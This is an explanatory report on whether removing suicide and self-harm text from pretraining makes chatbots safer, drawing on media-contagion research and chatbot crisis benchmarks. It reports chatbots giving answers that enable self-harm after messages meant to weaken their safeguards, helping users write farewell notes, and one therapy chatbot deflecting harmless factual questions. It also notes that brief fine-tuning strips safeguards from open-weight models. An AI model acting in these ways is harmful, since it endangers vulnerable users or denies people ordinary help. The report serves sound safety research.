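# Does removing self-harm content from pretraining help or hurt AI models that meet users in crisis?

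## What would be removed, and at what stage of a model's making?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained mainly on text that developers gather from the web. Some of that text concerns suicide and self-harm, including instructions as well as posts by people in despair, accounts of recovery, and the handbooks that crisis-line volunteers study. Developers can remove such text before training begins. Some people expect this to make chatbots safer for users in crisis, while others expect it to make them worse at helping.

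Clinicians often use "self-harm" to mean injury without any wish to die, as distinct from suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, groups the two together because they often occur in the same people and because AI systems have trouble telling the intent behind a message. "Self-harm content" here covers both. Anyone personally affected by this subject can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans in the UK; many other countries have their own crisis lines.

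### From raw text to a chatbot's answer

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make its predictions slightly better, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 550 billion tokens to train research models that they didn't intend to compete with the best models of their size. After pretraining alone, a model can continue almost any document in the same style, whether it is a recipe or a thread from a suicide forum.

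To filter pretraining text, the developer runs it through word lists or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) and removes whatever they flag. Pretraining often ends with a shorter phase on selected, higher-quality text, which also has to be filtered.

Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said in December 2025 that it rewards the model in training for appropriate answers. The company determines what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from data it generates based on its own idea of Claude's character. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language.

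Post-training changes what a model tends to say but leaves much of what it learned earlier in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier finding that further training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues review, a few hundred steps of further training or fewer were enough to undo the safeguards on such models.

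A third set of safeguards runs during the conversation. On Claude's website, a system prompt gives the model standing instructions for handling sensitive subjects, and a classifier scans the exchange and can bring up a banner with helplines. OpenAI's classifiers block some replies outright. Since May 2026, the company has also kept short notes about earlier warning signs, called "safety summaries" in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), so that ChatGPT can take a worrying remark in one chat into account when answering in another. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult user can name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert after trained staff have reviewed the conversation.

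All of this is part of the company's product, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer gets none of it unless they add it. Meta, for instance, publishes a separate safety classifier for its Llama models, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that outside developers decide whether to turn such protections on.

Filtering pretraining data does not change the pages a chatbot finds through web search. When a chatbot searches, it fetches pages and adds their text to its context, the material available to the model as it writes. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked dangerous biological knowledge, could still use it when someone supplied it in context.

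A developer can try to prevent method leakage, in which a model gives a user information that would help them carry out suicide or self-harm, at any of these stages. It can keep the model from learning the information, train the model to refuse, block the reply before it reaches the user, or keep certain pages out of the search results. All but the first mostly depend on the model or a classifier recognizing the danger when it arises. Many harmful replies contain no method. For example, a chatbot can agree with a user's hopelessness, or fail to see that an oblique remark was about dying. Deleting instructions doesn't prevent these replies, which developers mainly have to address through post-training and the safeguards around the conversation.

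### Five kinds of text

"Strip the self-harm content" sounds like a single policy until one looks at what the content is. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Kind of text | What it does | An invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Method information | Would help a person carry out suicide or self-harm | "The guide below explains, step by step, how to do it." |
| Promotional text | Encourages or romanticises suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | "In this group we don't talk about getting better." |
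| First-person distress | Gives someone's own account of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | "I haven't told anyone how bad the nights have become." |
| Recovery narrative | Tells how someone came through a crisis or stopped self-harming | "I rang my sister that evening, and two years on I'm glad I did." |
| Clinical and prevention text | Guides, trains or informs people who want to help | "Ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and stay with the person until help arrives." |

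A narrow policy would delete only the first row. A somewhat wider one would also delete the second, because a model might imitate such text. The widest would delete everything on the subject, including the advice on how to help. A simple filter that looked for the word "suicidal" would remove the prevention advice and leave the other four sentences, because only the last sentence in the table contains that word.

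Real documents mix these kinds of content. A forum thread may open with a person's distress, include a reply with method information, and end with a stranger's account of how they got through their own crisis. A filter that drops whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' filters do, would have to keep or remove the entire thread.

*Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024), a paper on moderating social media, divides the material differently. It grades suicide-related posts as illegal, harmful, potentially harmful or harmless. The grades measure a post's danger to readers, whereas much of the earlier work tried to detect danger to the author. A frightened post may show that its author needs urgent help but pose little risk to anyone else. A filter that used a detector of at-risk authors would remove first-person accounts of distress and could miss calmly written instructions for self-harm.

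Even a good scale of harm to readers does not transfer directly to training data. Moderators consider how a text affects people, as do the public-health bodies that write safe-messaging guidelines on how to discuss suicide without raising risk. A developer has to ask what a model will later do with the text. A post promoting self-harm might teach a model to imitate that way of talking or to recognise it.

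### Who the users in crisis are

Saltz and Leibowicz describe risk as a range that runs from self-harm that relieves acute emotional pain, through passive thoughts of being dead, to active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent and an attempt. People move in both directions along this range, sometimes within one conversation. "Users in crisis" are people anywhere on it who bring what they are going through to a chatbot, whether or not they state it openly.

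The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Multiplying the older share of users by this newer total gives about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share; its May 2026 posts describe these situations as rare without giving a figure.

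The estimate covers only one company's product, and it could be too high or too low. It leaves out users who show only implicit signs and those who self-harm without wanting to die. But OpenAI also says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of such rare conversations, and it warns that small changes in measurement can change the result substantially.

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, show that prevalence estimates depend heavily on definitions. They ran a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% qualified when the definition required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, but 4.90%, about 23 times as many, qualified when any mention of mental health was enough. The classifier caught 87% of the conversations that human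 reviewers had labelled as mental health and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Those error rates are respectable, but a detector with the same rates, looking for something true of 0.15% of users, would raise about 38 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI's detector would need to raise far fewer false alarms for its figure to be reliable, and the company's post does not give its error rates.

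Many more people use chatbots for ordinary low moods. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of those surveyed, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about eight million young people nationally. Most were presumably nowhere near a crisis. But 63.3% of these users had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, so any who get worse may tell only the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide. Her parents, closest friend and therapist had not known how serious things had become. ChatGPT had pointed her to the 988 line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

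People who turn to a chatbot in crisis may already have other help. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to a chatbot for comfort or advice. Most were already in clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. The more serious a participant's condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate to crisis services. The sample is small and self-reported, but if the pattern holds, the users who most need referral (being pointed to a crisis line or other human help) will welcome it least, and a lot will depend on what else the chatbot says.

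### The case for removal and the case against

The argument for removal is that a model cannot repeat what it never learned. Later safeguards leave the information in place and have to work every time. OpenAI acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations, which people in crisis may well have. Open-weight models may have no later safeguards at all. O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence that filtering can work. After they removed dual-use biology from the training text, their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Supporters can add that hardly any honest use of a chatbot requires instructions for suicide, so a model without them would lose very little usefulness.

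The argument against removal is that people rarely disclose a crisis in clinical language, and models learn how people do talk about it from text such as forum posts and recovery narratives. Without that text, a model may miss a hint or respond stiffly. Some knowledge of danger may also be protective. OpenAI points out that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A model that does not know why the request is dangerous may simply answer it. Filters also tend to remove more than their designers want. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also left groups vulnerable to discrimination more under-represented in the data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) calls filtering without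 over-censoring informative text a major challenge, and its approach includes rewriting harmful passages to keep their useful facts.

These arguments are partly about different kinds of text. The first is nearly all about information on methods, while the second is mostly about writing on distress, recovery and care. If a developer could remove only the instructions for self-harm, much of the disagreement would disappear. The rest is about whether a filter can separate these kinds of text cleanly, and whether a model needs to know something about methods to recognize that a user is in danger.

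### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this directly. In such an experiment, called a data ablation, researchers would train two models the same way, except that one's pretraining data would contain no self-harm text. They would give both the same post-training, then compare how often each reveals self-harm methods and how well each responds to people in distress. A better version would include several filtered models, each trained without a different one of the five kinds of self-harm text. Cost may partly explain the lack of published experiments, since each comparison requires training another model from scratch.

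Some published work comes close to this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar one for biology. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) proposes a way to sort harmful web text for filtering, but leaves training a model on the filtered data to future work.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Suicide-prevention research has measured how different kinds of writing affect human readers, but a model is not a reader in the same sense. Tests of current chatbots show how well they respond in a crisis, but the chatbots differ in so many ways that their scores are weak evidence about the effects of their pretraining text. Audits of web data and filters can show what a filter would remove by mistake, but not how losing that text affects a model. Pretraining experiments on other subjects, such as biology and toxic language, show how removing text affects a model, but it is hard to judge how closely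 self-harm resembles those subjects.

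## Which writing about suicide harms readers, and which helps them?

Suicides tend to rise after prominent news stories about a death by suicide. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel about a young man who takes his own life. Several European countries banned the book when readers seemed to be imitating him. Suicides appear to fall after stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until three boys remind him of the alternatives.

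Health organisations have turned these findings into safe-messaging guidelines, which detail the kinds of writing about suicide that can hurt people. The guidelines cover what someone tells an audience and don't limit what the speaker knows, so they are not a list of what a developer should delete from training data.

### What the guidelines advise

The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), written with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, is the fourth version of a guide for journalists first published in 2000. It advises them not to describe the method, name the place, lead with the story, keep repeating it, or report the details of suicide notes. It also advises against language that romanticises suicide or makes it look like a normal response to trouble. It encourages journalists to tell readers where to find help and publish stories of people who coped.

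It gives reasons for most of this advice. Describing a method makes vulnerable readers more likely to imitate the suicide. A simple explanation, such as the end of a relationship, encourages readers in the same position to identify with the person who died. Even correcting a myth can reinforce it, because people tend to remember the myth and forget the correction.

An American counterpart, *Best Practices and Recommendations for Reporting on Suicide* (2024), comes from the nonprofit Suicide Awareness Voices of Education and many partners, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Crisis Text Line. It gives much the same advice but pairs each thing to avoid with something to write instead. For instance, a reporter can mention that a note exists without sharing its contents.

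The Australian #chatsafe guidelines are for young people who talk about suicide and self-harm online. Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) updated them in *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* with a Delphi study, in which panels rate proposed statements over several rounds and see the earlier ratings before voting again. One panel had 29 suicide-prevention professionals and the other 74 young people, most of whom had experience of self-harm or suicide. A statement needed a "yes" from at least 80% of each panel. The 191 that passed cover topics including sharing one's own experiences, livestreams, online communities and influencers.

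A Delphi study measures agreement, so it can't establish that following the advice prevents harm. In the first round, young people strongly supported posting first-aid advice for self-harm injuries, but the professionals did not. The professionals were also more in favor of keeping posts about self-harm and scars off social media altogether. Nobody would object to a nurse giving a patient the same first-aid advice, so the professionals' reluctance presumably had more to do with who would post it and who would see it than with the information.

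### Reports of a death

Evidence for the Werther effect was anecdotal until the 1970s. In a 1974 study described by the World Health Organization, David Phillips looked at 33 months in which a front-page story about a suicide had appeared in the American press. Suicides rose significantly in 26 of those months.

More than 100 studies followed. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed those that compared the number of suicides before and after non-fictional media reports of suicide. It found 31 that met its criteria and based its main results on the 20 with a lower risk of bias. The table gives these results as rate ratios, where 1.13 means 13% more suicides than expected.

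| What the media reported | What the researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| One additional article about suicide of any kind | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The 30% rise in the second row is the best evidence for leaving methods out of news reports. It is the increase in deaths by the same method as the celebrity's in the weeks after reports that named the method. The figure doesn't come from a comparison with reports that left the method out, and some of the people who died might otherwise have died in another way.

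Information about methods probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A 30% rise in suicides by one method would raise total suicides by 13% only if that method already accounted for about 43% of them, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that a single method usually accounts for a limited share. This check is rough because the two figures come from somewhat different sets of studies, but it fits the researchers' view that suicides also rise because readers identify with the person who died and because heavy coverage can make suicide seem an acceptable way to deal with difficulties. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities, such as politicians, with whom the public may identify less. If this view is right, some harmful writing doesn't mention a method, and a filter that removes only instructions would leave it in.

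The third row weakens the case for removing everything on the subject, because additional articles about suicide in general were not associated with a clear rise in deaths. But this result comes from only five studies, mostly from one region and with a median follow-up of one day, and they did not separate harmful articles from helpful ones. The figure is also for a single article. At the upper end of the confidence interval, ten more articles would mean about 8% more suicides, so the studies don't rule out a harmful effect.

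These are all before-and-after comparisons, which cannot prove that the reports caused the deaths. The size of the celebrity effect varied widely between studies, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suspect that some studies that found no effect went unpublished. They also left out research on newly emerging methods. This omission matters because a report about a little-known method tells readers more than a report about a familiar one.

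The World Health Organization is nonetheless confident that the reports lead to additional deaths. If they only hastened suicides that would have happened anyway, the number of suicides should later fall below normal by a similar amount, and it doesn't. Changes in coverage also provide some evidence. After Viennese newspapers followed new guidelines and toned down their reports of suicides at one type of location, the suicide rate at those locations fell by 75% and the city's overall rate by 20%. Other things may have changed in those years, but such a large drop at those locations is hard to put down to coincidence.

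### Stories of people who came through

The Papageno effect got its name from *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010), a study of 497 articles about suicide that appeared in Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. The researchers coded each article for dozens of features. In the regions where the newspaper reached more than a tenth of the population, they compared the suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate in an earlier week.

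After articles about people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope, the weekly suicide rate fell by an average of 0.08 per 100,000 people. The correlation was weak (-0.11), so this type of article accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much the rate changed.

Other results from the same study are harder to reconcile with the guidelines. Suicide rates rose after articles that featured expert opinion, statistics or contact details for support services. Step-by-step descriptions of a method, which appeared in 107 articles, had no clear association with the rate. The researchers suggest that newspapers often used experts and figures to lend weight to alarming stories. They tested so many features that chance may well have produced some of the associations. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a text is safe because it quotes a psychiatrist. The category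 of clinical and prevention text should consist of treatment guidelines and training material, and a newspaper story that quotes an expert may belong elsewhere.

The evidence on recovery narratives is firmer because it comes from randomised trials. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) gathered individual participant data from eight trials. Participants received either a story of hope and recovery or comparable material unrelated to suicide. The main analysis covered six trials and only people with some existing vulnerability to suicide, 569 of whom provided follow-up data.

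Those who received the recovery stories had slightly fewer or weaker suicidal thoughts afterwards. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39), which statisticians usually call small. The trials followed people for four weeks at most. The stories had no clear effect on participants' willingness to seek help. Most of the eight trials were too small to be convincing alone, and only four showed a benefit when first published.

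Researchers have measured harm with observational studies of deaths, and benefit with experiments that mostly measure suicidal thoughts. An exception is a study of a song by the hip hop artist Logic that had the US crisis line's phone number as its title. According to the World Health Organization, during the 34 days when the song got the most public attention, the line received about 9,000 more calls than expected and there were 245 fewer suicides, a drop of 5.5%. This study is also a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weakness as the celebrity studies.

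The form of the story doesn't seem to matter much. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) lists earlier studies that found benefits from newspaper articles, films, documentaries, educational websites and YouTube videos, and itself tests social media posts, which are much shorter. Who the reader is may matter more. The first trials recruited from the general population or online, as *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* points out, so they provide less evidence about people ill enough to be under psychiatric care.

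### Asking someone about suicide

The World Health Organization says that talking openly about suicide does not lead a person to take their life, and can give them other options or time to reconsider. It lists the belief that raising the subject puts the idea in someone's head as a common myth. The trials of recovery stories lend this some indirect support, because vulnerable people's suicidal thoughts eased a little on average after they read or watched an account of someone else's.

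Some prevention programmes rely on asking people about self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz describe one called QPR, for "question, persuade and refer", which trains members of the public as "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, then encourages them to accept help and tells them where to get it.

It's a little surprising, then, that both #chatsafe panels rejected the first edition's advice to ask someone directly whether they are suicidal. Robinson and colleagues disagreed and included an explanation of why asking is not unsafe, noting that the panels had not endorsed it. They suggest that the panels may have rejected some important items because they wouldn't suit most situations. The panels were choosing advice for young people on social media, who may have no training and nobody to turn to if the answer is yes.

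### What a helper knows and doesn't say

Suppose a caller tells a crisis worker that they have a suicide plan and names a method. The worker has to understand roughly how dangerous the method is and how soon the caller could act on it, but has no reason to describe it back or add detail. A worker who had never heard of the method might misjudge the danger.

Medico-legal professionals have access to information about suicide methods and locations through their work, and nobody suggests they would do their jobs better without it. IASP's *Best Practices for Medico-Legal Professionals Who Work with the Media* advises them to think about safety before passing such details to journalists, and to take particular care with novel methods.

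Two standard parts of suicide prevention depend on this kind of knowledge. The first is safety planning, in which a helper and a person at risk prepare for the next crisis while the person is calm enough to think about it. They write down the signs that a crisis is starting, what has helped before, who the person can be with, and which services to contact. The plan usually ends with ways to make the person's surroundings safer.

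That last step is called lethal-means counselling. The helper asks what the person could use to harm themselves and works out with them how to put it out of reach for a while, perhaps by giving it to a relative. This can save lives because the delay may give the urge time to pass. The World Health Organization notes that acute risk is often short-lived and that many suicidal people are ambivalent about dying.

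Someone trying to make a home safer for a person in crisis needs to know which things in it are dangerous, including some that look harmless, and to notice when the person mentions having one nearby. They don't need instructions for using it. A model could in principle also learn what to keep away from a person in crisis without seeing a guide to suicide.

Prevention text, however, often mentions means of suicide. The website of *Best Practices and Recommendations for Reporting on Suicide* lists the kinds of objects to remove from the home of someone at risk. It also illustrates bad reporting with sample sentences, one of which describes how a named celebrity died. A filter that dropped every document mentioning a method would drop this website, even though it teaches people not to write such sentences.

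The comparison with a crisis worker is weak in assuming that the speaker can be trusted to withhold suicide instructions. A crisis worker has training and a supervisor, and a caller is unlikely to talk them into giving instructions. A chatbot withholds them because of post-training, whose effects may weaken over a long conversation and can be undone by anyone with an open-weight model. The case for letting a model know what a crisis worker knows therefore depends on how well safeguards control what it says.

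### From a newspaper's readers to one person in a chat

Newspaper editors write for thousands of people at once, most of them in no danger, and choose whether to bring up suicide at all. A chatbot replies to one person, who may already have brought it up. Some of the guidelines therefore make little sense for a chatbot, such as those about front-page placement. Keeping the word "suicide" out of headlines is also unhelpful advice for answering a person who has just used it. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation at such a moment may itself harm the user by abandoning them.

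The advice about methods applies much better to private conversations. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that news reports make a method come to mind more easily when someone is considering suicide. A private conversation could do the same, perhaps more effectively, since the person can ask for more detail.

The person in the chat is also likely to be more vulnerable than the average reader, and the same material can affect people differently. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which more vulnerable viewers became more suicidal after watching a film that ended in suicide, particularly if they identified with the character who died. Less vulnerable viewers had stronger emotional reactions instead. A population average could therefore understate the risk to someone in crisis.

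It is less clear that recovery narratives would work in a chat. People in the trials read or watched finished stories, and one explanation for the benefit is that vulnerable people identify with someone who has been through the same thing. A chatbot hasn't been through it, but it could pass on another person's story or suggest things that helped others. Neither is quite what the trials tested.

The biggest gap in the research concerns first-person posts about distress, which opponents of filtering particularly want to keep. The World Health Organization calls the research on suicide-related material online very limited. People at risk often report that social media makes them feel less alienated, and some say it has eased their suicidal thoughts, especially on message boards that offer constructive help. On other boards, people have learned about methods or encouraged each other towards suicide.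 The effect on readers seems to depend heavily on the replies, so a post's wording may be a poor guide to whether its thread helped or harmed them.

The research on readers gives the most support to training data filters that target method information and text that glorifies suicide. It gives little support to removing all other writing about suicide too, and recovery narratives seem mildly beneficial to readers. But these studies were of people, so they can't settle how a model would behave after training on the same text.

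In early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz wrote that AI companies had not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts, how to respond appropriately, or when to bring in human help. That March, the Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people, including staff from AI companies, mental health organisations and people who had experienced suicidal crises, to start working on shared guidance. During preparations for the meeting, one participant asked whether chatbots could act as gatekeepers, the people who ask others about suicide and direct them to care. A chatbot in that role would sometimes have to raise the subject itself.

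## How well do chatbots respond to people in crisis now?

Recent chatbots seldom encourage suicide or help with it when a user is obviously in danger. They do worse when the user only hints at what is wrong, and they often leave out some of the help clinicians would want them to offer. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers send a model invented messages and a second language model, called a judge, grades the replies. In the better tests, human experts check a sample of the judge's grades. None of the tests below includes the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

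*Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation*, published on 31 August 2026, reports the broadest test. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models such as GPT-4o.

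Most researchers test models through the interface that companies provide for software developers, which lacks some of the consumer app's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from banners with helplines, the apps were generally no safer. Tests through the developer interface are therefore a reasonable guide to what ordinary users get, except that they leave out the banners.

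### Requests for method information

In 2025, McBain and colleagues published a set of 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. The lowest-risk questions are requests for statistics and other general facts, and the highest-risk ones are requests for help in carrying out a suicide. In January 2026, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues put each question 100 times to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and to Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support (*Beyond Simulations*). A judge decided whether each reply answered the question directly.

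| Clinicians' risk grade | Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.25% |
| Low | 5 | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 26.6% |
| Medium | 10 | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| High | 5 | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Very high | 6 | 0% | 13.67% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

The three GPT models almost never answered the most dangerous questions, except for one that GPT-5.1 answered directly 81 times out of 100. That question accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.1's 13.67% rate. The high-risk questions are more worrying, because both later versions answered them more often than GPT-5 did. But there are only five high-risk questions, so a change in how a model treats one of them can move the average by 20 points.

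A direct answer is also not always harmful. The judge counted a reply as direct even if it added a crisis line after giving the requested fact. One of the five high-risk questions doesn't ask about methods, but comes from someone who has run out of treatments and wants to know whether suicide can be justified. One medium-risk question comes from a person with suicidal thoughts who is pleading for advice, and one low-risk question comes from someone worried about a friend. An evasive reply to either of these two would be a failure, even though it would look cautious on this measure.

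Stamatis and colleagues also used ten prompts about self-harm and suicide from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The judge found that 12% of GPT-5's first replies, 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's could enable self-harm or made it seem normal or positive. After a second message meant to weaken the model's safeguards, the figures were 13%, 54% and 23%. The significance tests reported for GPT-5.2 don't fit its percentages, so its two figures may contain an error.

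On two other sets of prompts, the same three models almost always replied safely. Every reply to an overtly dangerous request was safe, and at least 98.9% of replies were safe when the researchers spent many turns trying to persuade the models to give unsafe ones. Because that figure counts replies, the share of conversations with an unsafe reply could be much higher. GPT-5.2 gave 12 unsafe replies in the suicide scenario across 100 conversations of 11 turns each, so as many as 12 of those conversations could have included one.

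Estimates of how often the same model gives an unsafe reply range from zero to more than half, partly because the tests define failure differently. In the many-turn test, a reply counted as a failure only if it contained enough information to answer the original request, while the campaign group used a much wider definition of harm. Developers have also had years to train models against blunt requests, whereas less blatant ones require a model to weigh an innocent reading against a dangerous one.

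### A chatbot pretrained on therapy data

Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, chose the model's pretraining data with conversations like these in mind. According to Stamatis and colleagues, the company pretrained the model on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then fine-tuned it on expert annotations. If pretraining on text about distress and care makes a model respond better in a crisis, we might expect to see that in Ash.

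On the campaign group's self-harm and suicide prompts, only 0.4% of Ash's first replies were harmful, but this rose to 10% after the second message. Ash ran in these tests without the real product's separate safety classifier, so the low rate came from the model itself.

But Ash rarely answered questions directly. It did so for only about one in twenty of the very-low-risk questions, such as requests for national suicide rates. The table doesn't support Stamatis and colleagues' claim that Ash adjusts its directness to the risk more appropriately than a general-purpose model. GPT-5 becomes less direct at every step from very low risk to very high, whereas Ash's directness starts near zero, rises and then falls again. Ash may have learned to turn factual questions back to the person asking, as a therapist might, but that would be an odd response to a student looking up a statistic.

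The comparison can't show what the therapy data contributed, because Ash and the GPT models differ in fine-tuning and purpose as well as pretraining. Isolating its effect would have taken a data ablation. The study also doesn't report whether Ash's training text contained method information, so Ash's low leakage isn't evidence for filtering. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that models with little exposure to therapy-like dialogue may lack the clinical background to respond well in difficult cases. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which gives them an interest in the answer.

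The researchers also audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, all from users who had agreed to research use. A judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not.

In the September batch, the judge flagged 576 conversations, and the classifier had caught 300 of them. The psychologists read the other 276 and found a real risk in 45. Ash had offered crisis resources in 42 of those 45. The researchers used a stricter flagging rule for the December batch. That batch added 35 conversations with a risk that the classifier had missed, and Ash had offered resources in all of them.

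Three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged (0.38%) lacked crisis resources, and all three involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts. The true failure rate could be higher, since nobody read the conversations that the judge didn't flag. The audit also treated any offer of crisis resources as a success, regardless of how the rest of the conversation went, and it didn't count false alarms.

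Still, the conversational model caught 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close they were to acting. Later messages in the code didn't trigger the classifier, but Ash interpreted them correctly and brought up crisis resources. The code didn't have to be in Ash's training data, because the user had explained it, but Ash did have to connect the symbols with danger when they came up again, which is hard to do with a word list.

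### Distress that the user hasn't spelled out

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports a test of five models on 2,046 messages selected from 12 public mental health datasets. The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm and four other types of crisis, and each model received every message three times. A judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a protocol that psychologists and people with lived experience helped write.

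GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced very few harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast produced noticeably more. Harmful and inappropriate replies were a particular problem when users wrote about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The models were generally reliable when a user stated the crisis openly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly, relied on stock phrases and often misjudged the user's situation.

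Most of these were small or fast versions of their makers' models, and each saw a single message with no earlier conversation. The missing context makes the test harder than real use, but the test is also easier because a model's answers can't get worse as a conversation goes on. Longer tests have still found similar results. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes work by Mpathic, a Seattle company, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was subtle or built up slowly.

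In Transluce's simulations, many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models would still write stories or role-play about suicide when the details suggested that the user was the real subject. In a few cases they helped users write farewell notes. Transluce calls the creative writing a grey area. Refusing all such requests would be a poor solution, because people write about suicide for many reasons. In Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says the models help with the task partly because they aren't good at detecting the user's distress.

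OpenAI has argued that tests focus too much on emergencies. In September 2026 it released MentalHealthBench, which is meant to cover the wider range of conversations people have about their mental health (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). More than 80 licensed experts helped develop it. Emergencies that begin as ordinary conversations may be the hardest to test, because the tester has to decide when a good listener would have become worried.

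### From recognising a crisis to getting the user help

The most detailed recent test is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, most of them three messages long. Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians then rewrote them heavily, keeping 531 of the 4,613 drafted items word for word.

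The researchers ran 25 models through every conversation three times, and a panel of three judges marked the final replies. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another. The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%.

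| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
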